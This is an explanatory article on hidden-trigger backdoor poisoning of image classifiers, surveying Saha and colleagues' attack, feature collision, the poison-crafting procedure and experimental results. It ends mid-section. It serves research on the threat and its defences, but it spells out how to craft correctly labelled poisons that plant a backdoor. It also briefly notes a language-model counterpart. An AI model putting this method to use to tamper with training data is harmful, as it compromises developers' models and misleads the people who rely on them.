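# Hidden-trigger backdoors: data poisoning whose trigger never appears in the training data

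## What it means to hide the trigger from the training data

A hidden-trigger backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in an image classifier by altering some of its training pictures. The altered pictures look ordinary and have correct labels. The trained classifier works as its owner expects, except that it gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In most backdoor attacks the trigger also appears in the training pictures, but in this one the attacker doesn't use it until the trained model is in use.

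The attack is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. Poisoning is practical because people who build classifiers often take their images from the open web. An outsider can put altered files online and wait for a scraper to collect them, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of poisoning by their goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, targeted poisoning makes it misclassify one chosen input, and backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify any input that carries the trigger.

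### A backdoor with the trigger in plain view

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe a simple backdoor in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. They pasted a trigger, a small image about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, in separate experiments), onto copies of the stop-sign pictures and changed the label of those copies from "stop" to "speed limit". In the field's terms, "stop" is the source class, "speed limit" is the target class, and a stop-sign picture with the trigger pasted on is a patched source image.

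The resulting networks classified between 90 and 94 percent of patched stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87 to 90 percent, compared with 90 percent for a network trained without the backdoor, so they would have passed a routine accuracy check. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

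The attack works because training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels. In a relabelled stop-sign picture, only the patch supports the label "speed limit", so the network learns to associate the patch with that label. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a firm the user had hired to do all the training. According to Goldblum and colleagues, other researchers showed in the same year that an attacker who can only add images to the training set can get the same effect with far fewer images.

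A BadNets poisoned image has a wrong label and a visible patch, and either can reveal it to someone inspecting the data. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily the wrong labels can be detected. They hid 100 such images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then used a simple classifier, trained on 1,024 images known to be clean, to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its picture. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, all obviously mislabelled to a human, whereas a random 300 would have included fewer than one on average.

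The obvious way to keep every label correct is to paste the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this, but even when they patched a quarter of the target class's training images, the attack worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A network can learn to recognise a correctly labelled bird from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on the patch in the corner.

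If an attacker labels the poisoned images correctly, the backdoor loses most of its effect. Removing the trigger patch from those images as well would seem to leave the network nothing to learn the backdoor from. Hidden-trigger attacks get around this by exploiting how the network represents images internally.

### Features, and how to make two images collide

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to more complex shapes. The layers before the last one form the feature extractor, written $f$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its features. The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of these features.

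A developer who trains from scratch starts with random weights in every layer and needs a lot of data and computing time. Fine-tuning needs less of both, because the developer downloads a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection and trains it further on a smaller one. Often the developer freezes the feature extractor $f$ and retrains only the last layer. In that case $f$ is a fixed function that an attacker can also download.

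To exploit $f$, the attacker has to change an image's features a great deal while changing its appearance very little. The usual limit on the change in appearance is a perturbation bound, $\epsilon$, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with a bound of 16, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. The bound is a rough approximation of what a person would fail to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use bounds of this sort in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but call for better measures of perceptual similarity.

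Within the bound, the standard search method is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would best serve the attacker's objective.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in those directions.
4. Set any pixel that has strayed outside the bound back to the nearest permitted value, then return to step 2.

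Mądry and colleagues used the method to find small changes that cause a trained model to make mistakes. They ran the search 100,000 times from different random starting points on a single image, and it reached nearly the same degree of error each time, which suggests that an attacker loses little by running it only once. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats it as the standard benchmark attack. Poisoners apply the same procedure to training images, with a different objective.

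That objective comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attack makes a model misread one particular image, chosen in advance, and it needs no trigger: the attacker never touches the chosen image at all. Call that image $s$, and let $t$ be an ordinary picture from the class the model should wrongly output. The poison $z$ is the image that solves

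$$z = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(s)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - t\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of $s$. The second keeps its pixels close to $t$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. (Shafahi and colleagues call $s$ the "target" and $t$ the "base", which can be confusing because the target class in a backdoor attack is the class the attacker wants the model to output.) If $s$ is a dog and $t$ a fish, the poison looks like a fish to a person, who labels it "fish", but its features are almost the same as the dog's, which is called a feature collision. When the victim retrains the last layer, the decision boundary has to move to put the poison on the fish side, and the dog ends up on that side too.

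Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pre-trained network with frozen features, retraining only the last layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different chosen image, and the attack always succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6 percent, accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 points on average, and the decision boundary rotated by about 23 degrees. A version that replaced the second term with a strict bound of 2 per pixel did equally well. The setup favored the attacker, as the paper acknowledges, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit every training image, including the poisoned one.

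The attack is harder when all the layers are retrained. When Shafahi and colleagues added one poison to the training data of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the boundary barely moved. The earlier layers adjusted instead, returning the poison's features to those of its own class, and the chosen image kept its correct classification. The researchers then used about 50 poisons and blended a 30-percent-opaque copy of the chosen image into each, which raised the success rate to about 60 percent when they made a bird pass for a dog. Cinà and colleagues conclude that feature collision works only in fine-tuning. That is slightly too strong given the 60 percent success rate, but the blended version succeeds by putting a faint copy of the image it was meant to hide into the training data.

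Poison Frogs changes how a model classifies one chosen image. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) turns this method into a backdoor by making the poisons closely match source images with the trigger patch in feature space. Training on these poisons shifts the decision boundary so that the target class includes the region where such patched images lie.

### Three things called "hidden"

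The word "hidden" is used loosely in this literature, and three different properties go by it.

Some triggers are hard to see when the attacker uses them. WaNet, an attack surveyed in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), warps the geometry of a picture too slightly for a viewer to notice, but the training set still contains warped pictures. Saha and colleagues instead keep the trigger out of the training set and make it a plainly visible patch, reasoning that an attacker in the field can stick on a patch far more easily than adjust thousands of pixels.

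Other attacks put a faint trigger into correctly labelled training images. After their first attempt failed, Turner and colleagues used projected gradient descent to make target-class images harder to recognise, so that the network would have to rely on some other cue. They then added a faint pattern to all four corners, shifting pixel values by only 16. At test time they could show the same pattern at full strength. The attack worked with at least 300 poisoned images, and wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20 percent of the time, the full-strength pattern almost always succeeded.

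"Clean-label" attacks keep the correct labels, but most of them still place a trigger in the training data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) defines a clean-label attack as one that injects a trigger into target-class samples, and it inserts its own trigger through the internal representation of an image generator. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives a fixed pattern from a formula, without a surrogate model or any data, but the victim's network still has to learn that pattern from poisoned target-class images.

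In the strict sense, a hidden-trigger backdoor is one whose trigger never appears in the training images. Saha and colleagues use the term this way. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) does too, and achieves the same result by gradient matching, which alters images so that training on them pushes the weights in the direction the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines backdoor poisoning as adding the pattern to both the poisoned samples and the test samples, which does not quite fit these attacks. The poisoned images do still carry the trigger's influence, spread over many small pixel changes that affect the network but mean nothing to a person. Goldblum and colleagues describe a counterpart for language models, in which the poisoned sentences share no words with the phrase that later sets off the backdoor.

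### Who controls what, and what counts as success

| Stage | The attacker | The victim |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Picks a trigger, a source class and a target class; alters a limited number of target-class images within the perturbation bound and leaves them where the victim will find them | Collects the images and sees correct labels and no patch |
| Training | Plays no part | Fine-tunes a downloaded network or trains one from scratch, then checks its accuracy on clean images |
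| Use | Adds the trigger to source-class images | Meets the trigger for the first time |

The poison budget is the limit on how many training images the attacker may alter. The attacker does not need to control the labels, because an honest annotator will still label a poisoned image of a fish "fish". But the attacker must be able to alter both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks that require both. Poison Frogs needs no access at test time, but it targets only a single image. A backdoor is meant to work on any source-class image the attacker can add a patch to, including images that did not exist when the attacker made the poisons.

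Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the victim's model. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, a gray-box attacker knows only its architecture, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Feature collision depends on $f$, so it works best in the white-box case. White-box access is plausible when the victim freezes the features of a popular public network, because the attacker can download the same weights. Without the weights, the attacker has to craft the poisons on a surrogate model and hope they also work on the victim's.

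Success has two parts. Accuracy on clean images must stay close to that of an unpoisoned model, or the victim will reject the model or go back and look at the data. And the model must misread patched source images. The usual measure is the attack success rate,

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,F(\tilde{s}) = \text{target class}\,\right],$$

where $F$ is the victim's model and $\tilde{s}$ is a patched image drawn from the source class, one that neither the attacker nor the victim used earlier. Turner and colleagues count images from every class except the target, which is a harder test, so their percentages and those for a single source class do not compare directly.

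A patch can also cause errors with no backdoor present, by covering part of the picture. When Gu and colleagues added the yellow square to signs, their clean network's average accuracy fell from 90 to 82 percent. The same square reduced accuracy to 1.3 percent in the network they had poisoned to give random wrong answers. The backdoor accounts for the difference between 82 and 1.3 percent, so a success rate means little unless someone has also tested the patched images on a clean model.

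## The original attack on fine-tuned image classifiers

Saha and colleagues posted their attack online in September 2019 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2020. The white-box attack targets a developer who retrains only the last layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

For one pair of classes in the experiments, the attacker wants the finished classifier to mistake a mountain bike for an iPod whenever a small coloured square appears in the picture. Mountain bikes are the source class and iPods the target class, so every poison has to look like an ordinary picture of an iPod.

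### A poison that matches a patched image

The attacker first pastes the trigger on a photograph of a mountain bike:

$$\tilde{s} = s \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m .$$

Here $s$ is the photograph, and $p$ is an image of the same size with the trigger at the chosen position. The mask $m$ is 1 for the pixels under the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result $\tilde{s}$ has the trigger's pixels inside the square and the original pixels outside it.

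The attacker never releases this patched picture. Its only use is to mark a place in feature space, which the attacker then tries to reach from an ordinary iPod picture $t$:

$$z = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - t\|_\infty < \epsilon .$$

The expression $\|x - t\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ was 16 in the main experiments. The solution $z$ looks like an iPod to a person, but its features are close to those of a mountain bike with a coloured square on it.

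In Poison Frogs, Shafahi and colleagues match a test image that the attacker must already have. Saha and colleagues instead match an image that the attacker makes, which represents a whole class of future images. They also replace the penalty on visible changes with a strict limit on how much each pixel can change.

Sabour and colleagues used the same formula in 2016, before either attack, against models that had already finished training. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes how they altered one image within a per-pixel limit until its internal representation was as close as possible to that of a second image, the "guide". Their altered image had to fool a model directly, whereas a hidden-trigger poison only has to move the decision boundary.

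### Covering images and positions the attacker has not seen

Solving the objective once gives one poison, matched to one mountain bike with the square in one position. That might be enough to make the classifier misread the same photograph with the same patch. The attacker, however, wants the trigger to work on mountain bikes that nobody has photographed yet, and wherever in the picture it happens to land. Saha and colleagues therefore craft a set of $K$ poisons together:

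1. Choose $K$ pictures $t_1, \dots, t_K$ from the target class, and start each poison $z_k$ as an exact copy of its $t_k$.
2. Draw $K$ source images at random and paste the trigger on each at a random position.
3. Compute the features of all the poisons and all the patched images. Pair them off greedily: match two that lie close together, remove both from the pool, and continue until every poison has a partner.
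4. Move all the poisons one step of projected gradient descent towards the features of their partners.
5. Discard the patched images and return to step 2, until the distances are small.

In symbols, with $a(k)$ as the partner of poison $k$, each round takes one step towards minimising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|f(z_k) - f(\tilde{s}_{a(k)})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z_k - t_k\|_\infty < \epsilon \;\text{ for every } k .$$

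Using new source images in each round keeps the poisons from fitting details specific to a few photographs. If the attacker reused the same mountain bikes, the poisons could end up matching a particular forest path or red frame, which wouldn't help the attack work on other bikes. With new photographs each time, the poisons move consistently only towards the features that patched mountain bikes have in common.

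Placing the trigger at random positions matters for a similar reason. Networks such as AlexNet, which the main experiments use, end in layers that give each region of the picture its own weights, so the same square produces different features in the top left corner than in the bottom right. Poisons crafted for a single corner would train the last layer to respond to the trigger only in that corner.

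The pairing step is less obvious. Suppose the attacker paired poisons and patched images at random in each round. Averaged over many rounds, the squared distance that a poison $z$ is trying to reduce would be

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|^2 = \|f(z) - \mu\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the features of all patched source images. Every poison would head for the same point, the middle of the cloud, and the outer parts would have no poison near them. Letting each poison chase its nearest patched image would avoid this, but several poisons could then chase the same one. One-to-one matching by distance spreads the poisons over the cloud, and a poison that starts near one part of it will tend to stay there from round to round.

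If the matching were exact, the sum would be the squared Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features, up to a factor of $K$. The Wasserstein distance is a standard measure of how far one set of points has to move to coincide with another. Greedy matching only approximates it, but this does little harm here because the patched images change in the next round.

That is also why the attacker takes only one gradient step per round. More steps would bring the poisons closer to partners that are about to be replaced. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), a later study with the same method, allowed up to 5,000 such steps.

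### How the last layer learns a trigger it never saw

The classifier responds to the coloured square even though the victim's training set contains no picture of it, because the last layer, the only part that learns, receives features and labels rather than pictures. A perfect poison gives this layer the features of a patched mountain bike with the label "iPod". A BadNets poison, which is a patched mountain bike with a false label, would give it exactly the same features and label.

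A small example with two features illustrates this. The first feature separates mountain bikes (−1) from iPods (+1). The second is 0 for ordinary pictures of either kind, but the trigger raises it to 1. The trigger also covers part of the bike, which moves the first feature from −1 to −0.5. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs "iPod" if the sum is positive and "mountain bike" if it is negative.

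The maximum-margin weights classify every training image correctly and keep the boundary as far as possible from the nearest one. They are given by the shortest weight vector $(w_1, w_2)$ that scores every iPod at least 1 and every mountain bike at most −1. With clean data, both requirements reduce to $w_1 \ge 1$ and leave $w_2$ unconstrained, so the shortest vector is $(1, 0)$.

Now add poisons at $(-0.5, 1)$ with the label "iPod". They bring a new requirement,

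$$-0.5\,w_1 + w_2 \ge 1 ,$$

and the shortest vector that meets both requirements is $(1, 1.5)$.

| Image | Features | Score with clean weights (1, 0) | Score with poisoned weights (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain bike (source) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| iPod (target) | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Mountain bike with trigger | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +1 |

The clean classifier still recognises the patched mountain bike, though less decisively than it recognises an unpatched one. The poisoned classifier labels the patched bike an iPod, with a score as high as a real iPod gets. The scores of ordinary pictures are unchanged, so a victim who checks accuracy on clean images would not notice the attack. Allowing the layer to add an offset to its scores doesn't change these results, because the best offset in this example is zero.

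There is good reason to expect training to end up near these weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that ordinary gradient descent with the usual classification loss tends towards the maximum-margin direction whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes, even though the loss has no explicit margin term. Convergence is very slow, with the gap shrinking roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so a real last layer is still some way short of the limit after a few epochs. Optimisers that adapt their step sizes can also end up elsewhere.

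The same theory explains how the attack can succeed even when poisons are a minority. Suppose the training set has 800 mountain bikes, 800 iPods and 100 poisons, and the weights start at zero. At first all the images have equal influence, and the first step goes in the direction $(1550, 100)$. Weights in that direction still classify a patched mountain bike correctly, by a wide margin. But an image's influence on training shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in that image's label. The 1,600 clean images soon contribute almost nothing, while the poisons are still misclassified and continue to affect the weights. The second weight grows until the classifier assigns the poisons their training label.

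In this idealised limit, 100 identical poisons would have no more effect than one. Extra poisons help by bringing the weights to the limit sooner and by occupying different places in feature space. The second effect matters more for new images. With the weights at $(1, 1.5)$, the boundary is about 0.55 from the poison, so any patched mountain bike whose features fall within 0.55 of the poison will be classified as an iPod. So will many that fall further away, if they are on the poison's side of the boundary.

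Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) made the point about spread precise in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. If a linear classifier gives a set of poisons the same label, it must also give that label to every point in their convex hull, the region between them. If a point lies outside the hull, some linear classifier can label all the poisons one way and that point the other. Zhu and colleagues drew an example in which the two points closest to the target image were poisons, but the attack still failed because the classifier's boundary passed between the image and the poisons.

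Poisons spread across the cloud of patched source images enclose more of it than poisons bunched in the middle. But the guarantee applies only loosely to the real attack, because a new patched image will almost never lie inside the poisons' convex hull. AlexNet's last layer receives 4,096 features, while the hull of 100 poisons has at most 99 dimensions. The attack therefore depends on new patched images landing close to the hull, and on the classifier's margin being wide enough to include them.

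The two-feature example also makes the attack look easier than it is, because the trigger has its own feature. In a real network, the features that respond to the square also respond to other things. A clean image of a mountain bike with features $(-1, 0.7)$, perhaps because of a bright sticker on the frame, would score +0.05 with the poisoned weights and be classified as an iPod. The backdoor should therefore slightly reduce accuracy on clean images, and in the experiments it did.

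### Results with two classes

For the main test, Saha and colleagues drew ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, the victim fine-tuned AlexNet as a separate two-class classifier, using 800 clean images per class plus 100 poisons in the target class. The triggers were randomly generated coloured squares, 30 pixels on a side, that covered just under 2 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The researchers then pasted the trigger at random positions on source images that had not been used to craft the poisons or train the classifier.

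The clean model classified 99.3 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 98.2 percent for the poisoned model. On patched source images, the clean model's accuracy was 98.7 percent, so the square alone caused almost no errors. The poisoned model's accuracy on those images was 43.7 percent.

With only two classes, every source image the model gets wrong lands in the target class, so a fall in accuracy to 43.7 percent means an attack success rate of about 56 percent. An attacker who sticks the square on one mountain bike is slightly more likely to succeed than fail. That is a serious fault in a classifier that otherwise makes one or two mistakes in a hundred, but it is well below the 100 percent success rate of Poison Frogs. The results also vary widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

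Saha and colleagues repeated the test on random pairs from CIFAR-10, hand-picked pairs from ImageNet, and pairs of dog breeds.

| Pairs | Accuracy on patched source images, clean model | Same, poisoned model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 99% | 44% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 99% | 18% | 82% |
| ImageNet, picked by hand | 100% | 43% | 57% |
| ImageNet, dog breeds | 95% | 42% | 58% |

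The attack was hardly more successful on dog breeds than on less similar classes, even though two breeds look far more alike than a bicycle and a music player, which gives a poison less distance to cover in feature space. The backdoor doesn't account for all of the 58 percent success rate on dogs, since the clean model already confused 5 percent of the patched dog images. The much higher figure for CIFAR-10 shouldn't be attributed to the choice of classes, because that experiment used small images and a different network.

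### Changing the bound, the patch and the number of poisons

Saha and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on the random ImageNet pairs. All three groups include the middle settings of the main experiment (a bound of 16, a 30-pixel patch and 100 poisons).

| Setting | Value | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation bound | 8 | 54% | 98.1% |
| | 16 | 56% | 98.2% |
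| | 32 | 58% | 98.4% |
| Patch width in pixels | 15 | 37% | 98.0% |
| | 30 | 56% | 98.2% |
| | 60 | 88% | 98.9% |
| Number of poisons | 50 | 40% | 98.8% |
| | 100 | 56% | 98.2% |
| | 200 | 70% | 97.6% |
| | 400 | 79% | 96.1% |

The perturbation bound made the least difference. Quadrupling it raised success by about 4 points, which is small compared with the spread between pairs. Changes of up to 8 out of 255 are apparently enough to move an image's features most of the way to the attacker's target, so an attacker could use the smaller bound and leave fainter traces with little loss of success.

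Those traces can be a problem for feature collision in general. The method pushes each of hundreds or thousands of features towards a given value, and Zhu and colleagues found that the search often does this by drawing the other image into the poison. In one of their pictures of a hook, almost a whole fish became visible. A tight bound limits how clearly the other image can show.

Patch size mattered most, and the two-feature example suggests why. Suppose a smaller trigger moves a mountain bike's features only from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-0.8, 0.4)$. The layer then needs a large weight on the second feature to pick up the weaker signal, so poisons at that point force the weights to $(1, 4.5)$. The distance from the poison to the boundary shrinks from 0.55 to 0.22, so fewer new patched images fall on the iPod side. A clean mountain bike is also easier to misread, because it now needs a second feature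 of only 0.22, down from 0.67. Consistent with this, measured accuracy on clean images rose with patch size, though by less than a point.

A 60-pixel patch also covers four times the area of a 30-pixel one, so some of the extra errors could come from hiding more of the object. A larger patch makes the attack more reliable but easier to notice, since a large square in front of the camera is harder to pass off as a sticker.

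Adding poisons made the attack more successful, but each doubling helped less. Going from 50 to 100 added 16 points, from 100 to 200 added 14, and from 200 to 400 added 9. The extra poisons also lowered accuracy on clean images. With 400 poisons, one for every two clean iPod images, the classifier got nearly 4% of clean images wrong, against less than 1% for an unpoisoned model. A victim who knew what accuracy to expect on such an easy task might become suspicious.

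### Twenty classes and a thousand

With more than two classes, the model can misclassify a patched image without assigning it to the target class, so ordinary errors inflate the attack success rate less. In a 20-class version of the ImageNet task, the poisoned model assigned 69.3 percent of patched images from one source class to the target class, compared with the 5 percent expected from random guessing.

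Saha and colleagues also tried to build a backdoor that would work on any of the other 19 classes. Its success rate fell to 30.7 percent, still about six times what guessing would give. The poisons now had to cover patched bicycles, birds and furniture, which lie much further apart in feature space than the members of one class. An attacker who cares about a single kind of object, such as stop signs, needs only the narrower backdoor, which is easier to build.

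On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded 36 percent of the time with 400 poisons and 63.4 percent with 1,000. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so 1,000 poisons make up less than a tenth of a percent of them. But each class has only about 1,200 images on average, so 1,000 poisons would nearly double the number of iPod pictures in the target class, and anyone who counted the images in each class would notice. Even 400 would enlarge the class by about a third.

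Subramanya and colleagues returned to the 1,000-class task three years later with newer networks. They used the same ten pairs of classes, with 600 poisons per pair, and retrained only the last layer. The attack's average success rate was 34.8 percent on ResNet50, 41.8 on ResNet18 and 55 on VGG16, all convolutional networks like AlexNet. On three vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches, it was 38.4 percent (PatchConv), 61.4 (ViT-Base) and 83.9 (CaiT). Each poisoned model's accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.3 points of the clean model's, and none of the clean models classified a source image with the trigger patch as the target class.

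A better classifier was no protection. CaiT had the highest clean accuracy of the six, 85.3 percent, and was by far the easiest to attack. Nor did the type of network settle the matter, since PatchConv did better against the attack than VGG16 did. The figures for individual pairs are more erratic still:

| Source class → target class | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | ViT-Base | PatchConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
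| Slot machine → Australian terrier | 6% | 22% | 56% | 58% |
| Can opener → cockatoo | 18% | 42% | 32% | 6% |
| Hot dog → toyshop | 60% | 42% | 60% | 18% |
| Electric locomotive → tiger beetle | 28% | 48% | 84% | 80% |
| Average of all ten pairs | 34.8% | 41.8% | 61.4% | 38.4% |

Each figure for a single pair is based on 50 photographs, the number ImageNet provides per class for testing, so chance alone could shift it by about 7 points. That is far too little to explain the ranges of 6 to 60 percent on ResNet50 and 6 to 80 percent on PatchConv.

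Subramanya and colleagues attribute the spread in success rates to how similar the two classes are. Similarity can only be part of the explanation, because the attack on the same pair, slot machines and terriers, nearly always failed on ResNet50 but succeeded more than half the time on ViT-Base. Success presumably depends on how each network arranges the two classes and the trigger in its feature space. An attacker with a copy of the network could try several pairs or triggers and use whichever worked best, so averages over random pairs and triggers would understate the danger.

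Their results also show why a fall in accuracy is a poor measure of the attack's success when there are many classes. The poisoned ViT-Base classified 21.4 percent of patched source images correctly, 61.4 percent as the target class, and about 17 percent as some other class. The attack therefore succeeded on 61.4 percent of the images, although the network got 78.6 percent wrong. The network would have misclassified many of the 17 percent without any trigger, since it also got 23 percent of the unpatched source images wrong.

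### Speech, and attackers who know less

The objective can also be used on data other than images. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied it in *DRL-CLBA* to networks that recognise spoken commands, speakers and emotions. They add a trigger sound to recordings from the source class and keep those recordings out of the training set. They then alter recordings from the target class until their features match those of the triggered recordings.

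Huang and colleagues' comparisons suggest which parts of the method could be improved. Their success rates are averages over four networks on a set of 35 spoken commands, with poisons making up 0.8 percent of the training data, or more than a quarter of an average class. With a single-frequency tone as the trigger and projected gradient descent to craft the poisons, which is close to the original method, the attack succeeded about 44 percent of the time. An earlier attack that also uses gradient descent, but has a neural network embed the trigger in each recording, reached 72 percent. Huang and colleagues kept the embedded trigger, replaced gradient descent with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and reached 88 percent.

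The choice of trigger thus seems to have mattered more than the search method, at least for sound. Saha and colleagues used random squares and didn't try to find good ones. However, a trigger woven into a recording is less convenient than a sticker that works on any object it is attached to, because the attacker has to process each recording with software before playing it.

Huang and colleagues also reward their policy when the attacker's own copy of the model still assigns the poison to its true class. In an ablation, removing that reward lowered success on one network from 88 to 75 percent, which suggests that closeness to the patched source is not the only thing that matters in a poison.

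Zhu and colleagues explain that feature collision depends heavily on having the victim's own feature extractor because two networks trained on the same images represent them differently. A poison that matches its target image in one network's feature space will probably miss it in the other's. For attacks on a single image, they proposed surrounding that image with poisons in feature space, which leaves more room for error. This succeeded more than half the time against unfamiliar networks while poisoning 1 percent of the training set. Huang and colleagues report a smaller loss than this reasoning would suggest. Their attack succeeded 77 to 84 percent of the time when the victim used a different architecture from the one used to craft the poisons, compared with 88 to 91 percent when the architectures were the same.

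Researchers still assume the attacker has this knowledge when they test defences. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training sets, gives its feature-collision attacker the exact pre-trained extractor that the victim will fine-tune. The assumption fails once the victim changes the features, because the poisons were designed for the original ones. The attack weakens as the victim retrains more layers, and Souri and colleagues found it ineffective against networks trained from scratch.

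## The 2021 re-test and why the attack needs frozen features

Saha and colleagues expected their attack to weaken if the victim retrained more than the last layer, and ran one experiment to see how much. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, called fc6, fc7 and fc8. In the main experiments, the attacker matched features at the output of fc7 and the victim retrained only fc8. In this test, the attacker matched features at the output of conv5, the last convolutional layer, and the victim retrained either fc8 alone or all three fully connected layers, starting from random weights.

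The poisoned classifiers correctly labeled 50.4 percent of patched source images with one layer retrained and 64.6 percent with three. Because there were only two classes, every error put a source image in the target class. The attack success rate thus fell from about 50 percent to about 35. Accuracy on clean images was above 98 percent in both cases, so the backdoor was still hard to notice.

The experiment was easier for the attacker than it may seem, because conv5 stayed frozen. The victim retrained only the layers above the point where the poisons matched the patched images. If the match at conv5 were perfect, no number of new layers could separate a poison from a patched mountain bike, since both would have the same features. Real matches are imperfect, and three layers can learn a curved boundary that separates the two where a single flat boundary would fail. The attack would face a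 harder test if the victim also retrained the layers that produce the matched features.

### What happens to a poison when every layer can change

In the earlier two-feature example, ordinary iPods lie at $(1, 0)$, and the poisons lie with the patched mountain bikes at $(-0.5, 1)$. Training can fit the poisons' "iPod" label in two ways. It can put more weight on the trigger feature, which is the only option when the features are frozen. Or it can change the feature extractor so that the poisons no longer lie at that point.

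Suppose training moves the poisons all the way to $(1, 0)$. Their requirement changes from $-0.5\,w_1 + w_2 \ge 1$ to $w_1 \ge 1$, which the clean iPods already impose, so the shortest weight vector is again $(1, 0)$. If the patched mountain bike is still at $(-0.5, 1)$, it scores $-0.5$, and the classifier correctly labels it a mountain bike despite the trigger.

A partial move can leave the backdoor intact. If the poisons move halfway, to $(0.25, 0.5)$, a last layer with no offset still needs the weights $(1, 1.5)$, and the patched bike still scores +1. If they move four-fifths of the way, to $(0.7, 0.2)$, the weights become about $(1.32, 0.38)$ and the patched bike's score drops to $-0.28$. In this picture, a brief or gentle retraining could leave in place a backdoor that a longer one would remove.

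Shafahi and colleagues disguised a frog as an airplane in feature space, then retrained every layer of a real network and saw the poison move back to the frogs. They argue that a poison exploits flaws in the network's early filters, which overreact to certain faint patterns of pixels, and that training on the poison with its correct label corrects those flaws. Because the poison is a picture of a frog, the network has plenty of other evidence for grouping it with the frogs. The airplane isn't in the training set, so nothing in training moves it along with the poison.

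Their remedy of blending a faint copy of the chosen image into about 50 poisons worked differently from the attack on frozen features. The last layer's boundary rotated by only fractions of a degree, and the chosen image's features moved into the wrong class along with those of the poisons. The attack needed the blended copy, varied starting pictures and feature matching to work reliably.

The blended copy also makes the remedy unsuitable for a hidden trigger. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated this attack on a network whose layers were all retrained, and it succeeded in 92 percent of trials. When they allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 out of 255, it succeeded in 7 percent. An attacker with a hidden trigger would have to blend in a picture of a patched mountain bike, which would put a faint copy of the trigger into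 the training data.

Training from scratch is even worse for the attacker. A network that starts from random weights learns its own features, and these will likely represent the poison as just an iPod with some noise on it. The poison may never come close to a patched mountain bike in feature space at any point in training.

Frozen features also make models more vulnerable to other kinds of poisoning. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) reports that an attack meant to ruin a model's overall accuracy lowered it by about 75 points when the victim trained only a new last layer, and by about 26 points when the victim started from the same weights but trained the whole network.

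### Repeating the original attack and changing its conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much published poisoning attacks depended on the conditions their inventors had chosen. They first reproduced each attack under conditions close to the original ones, then changed those conditions.

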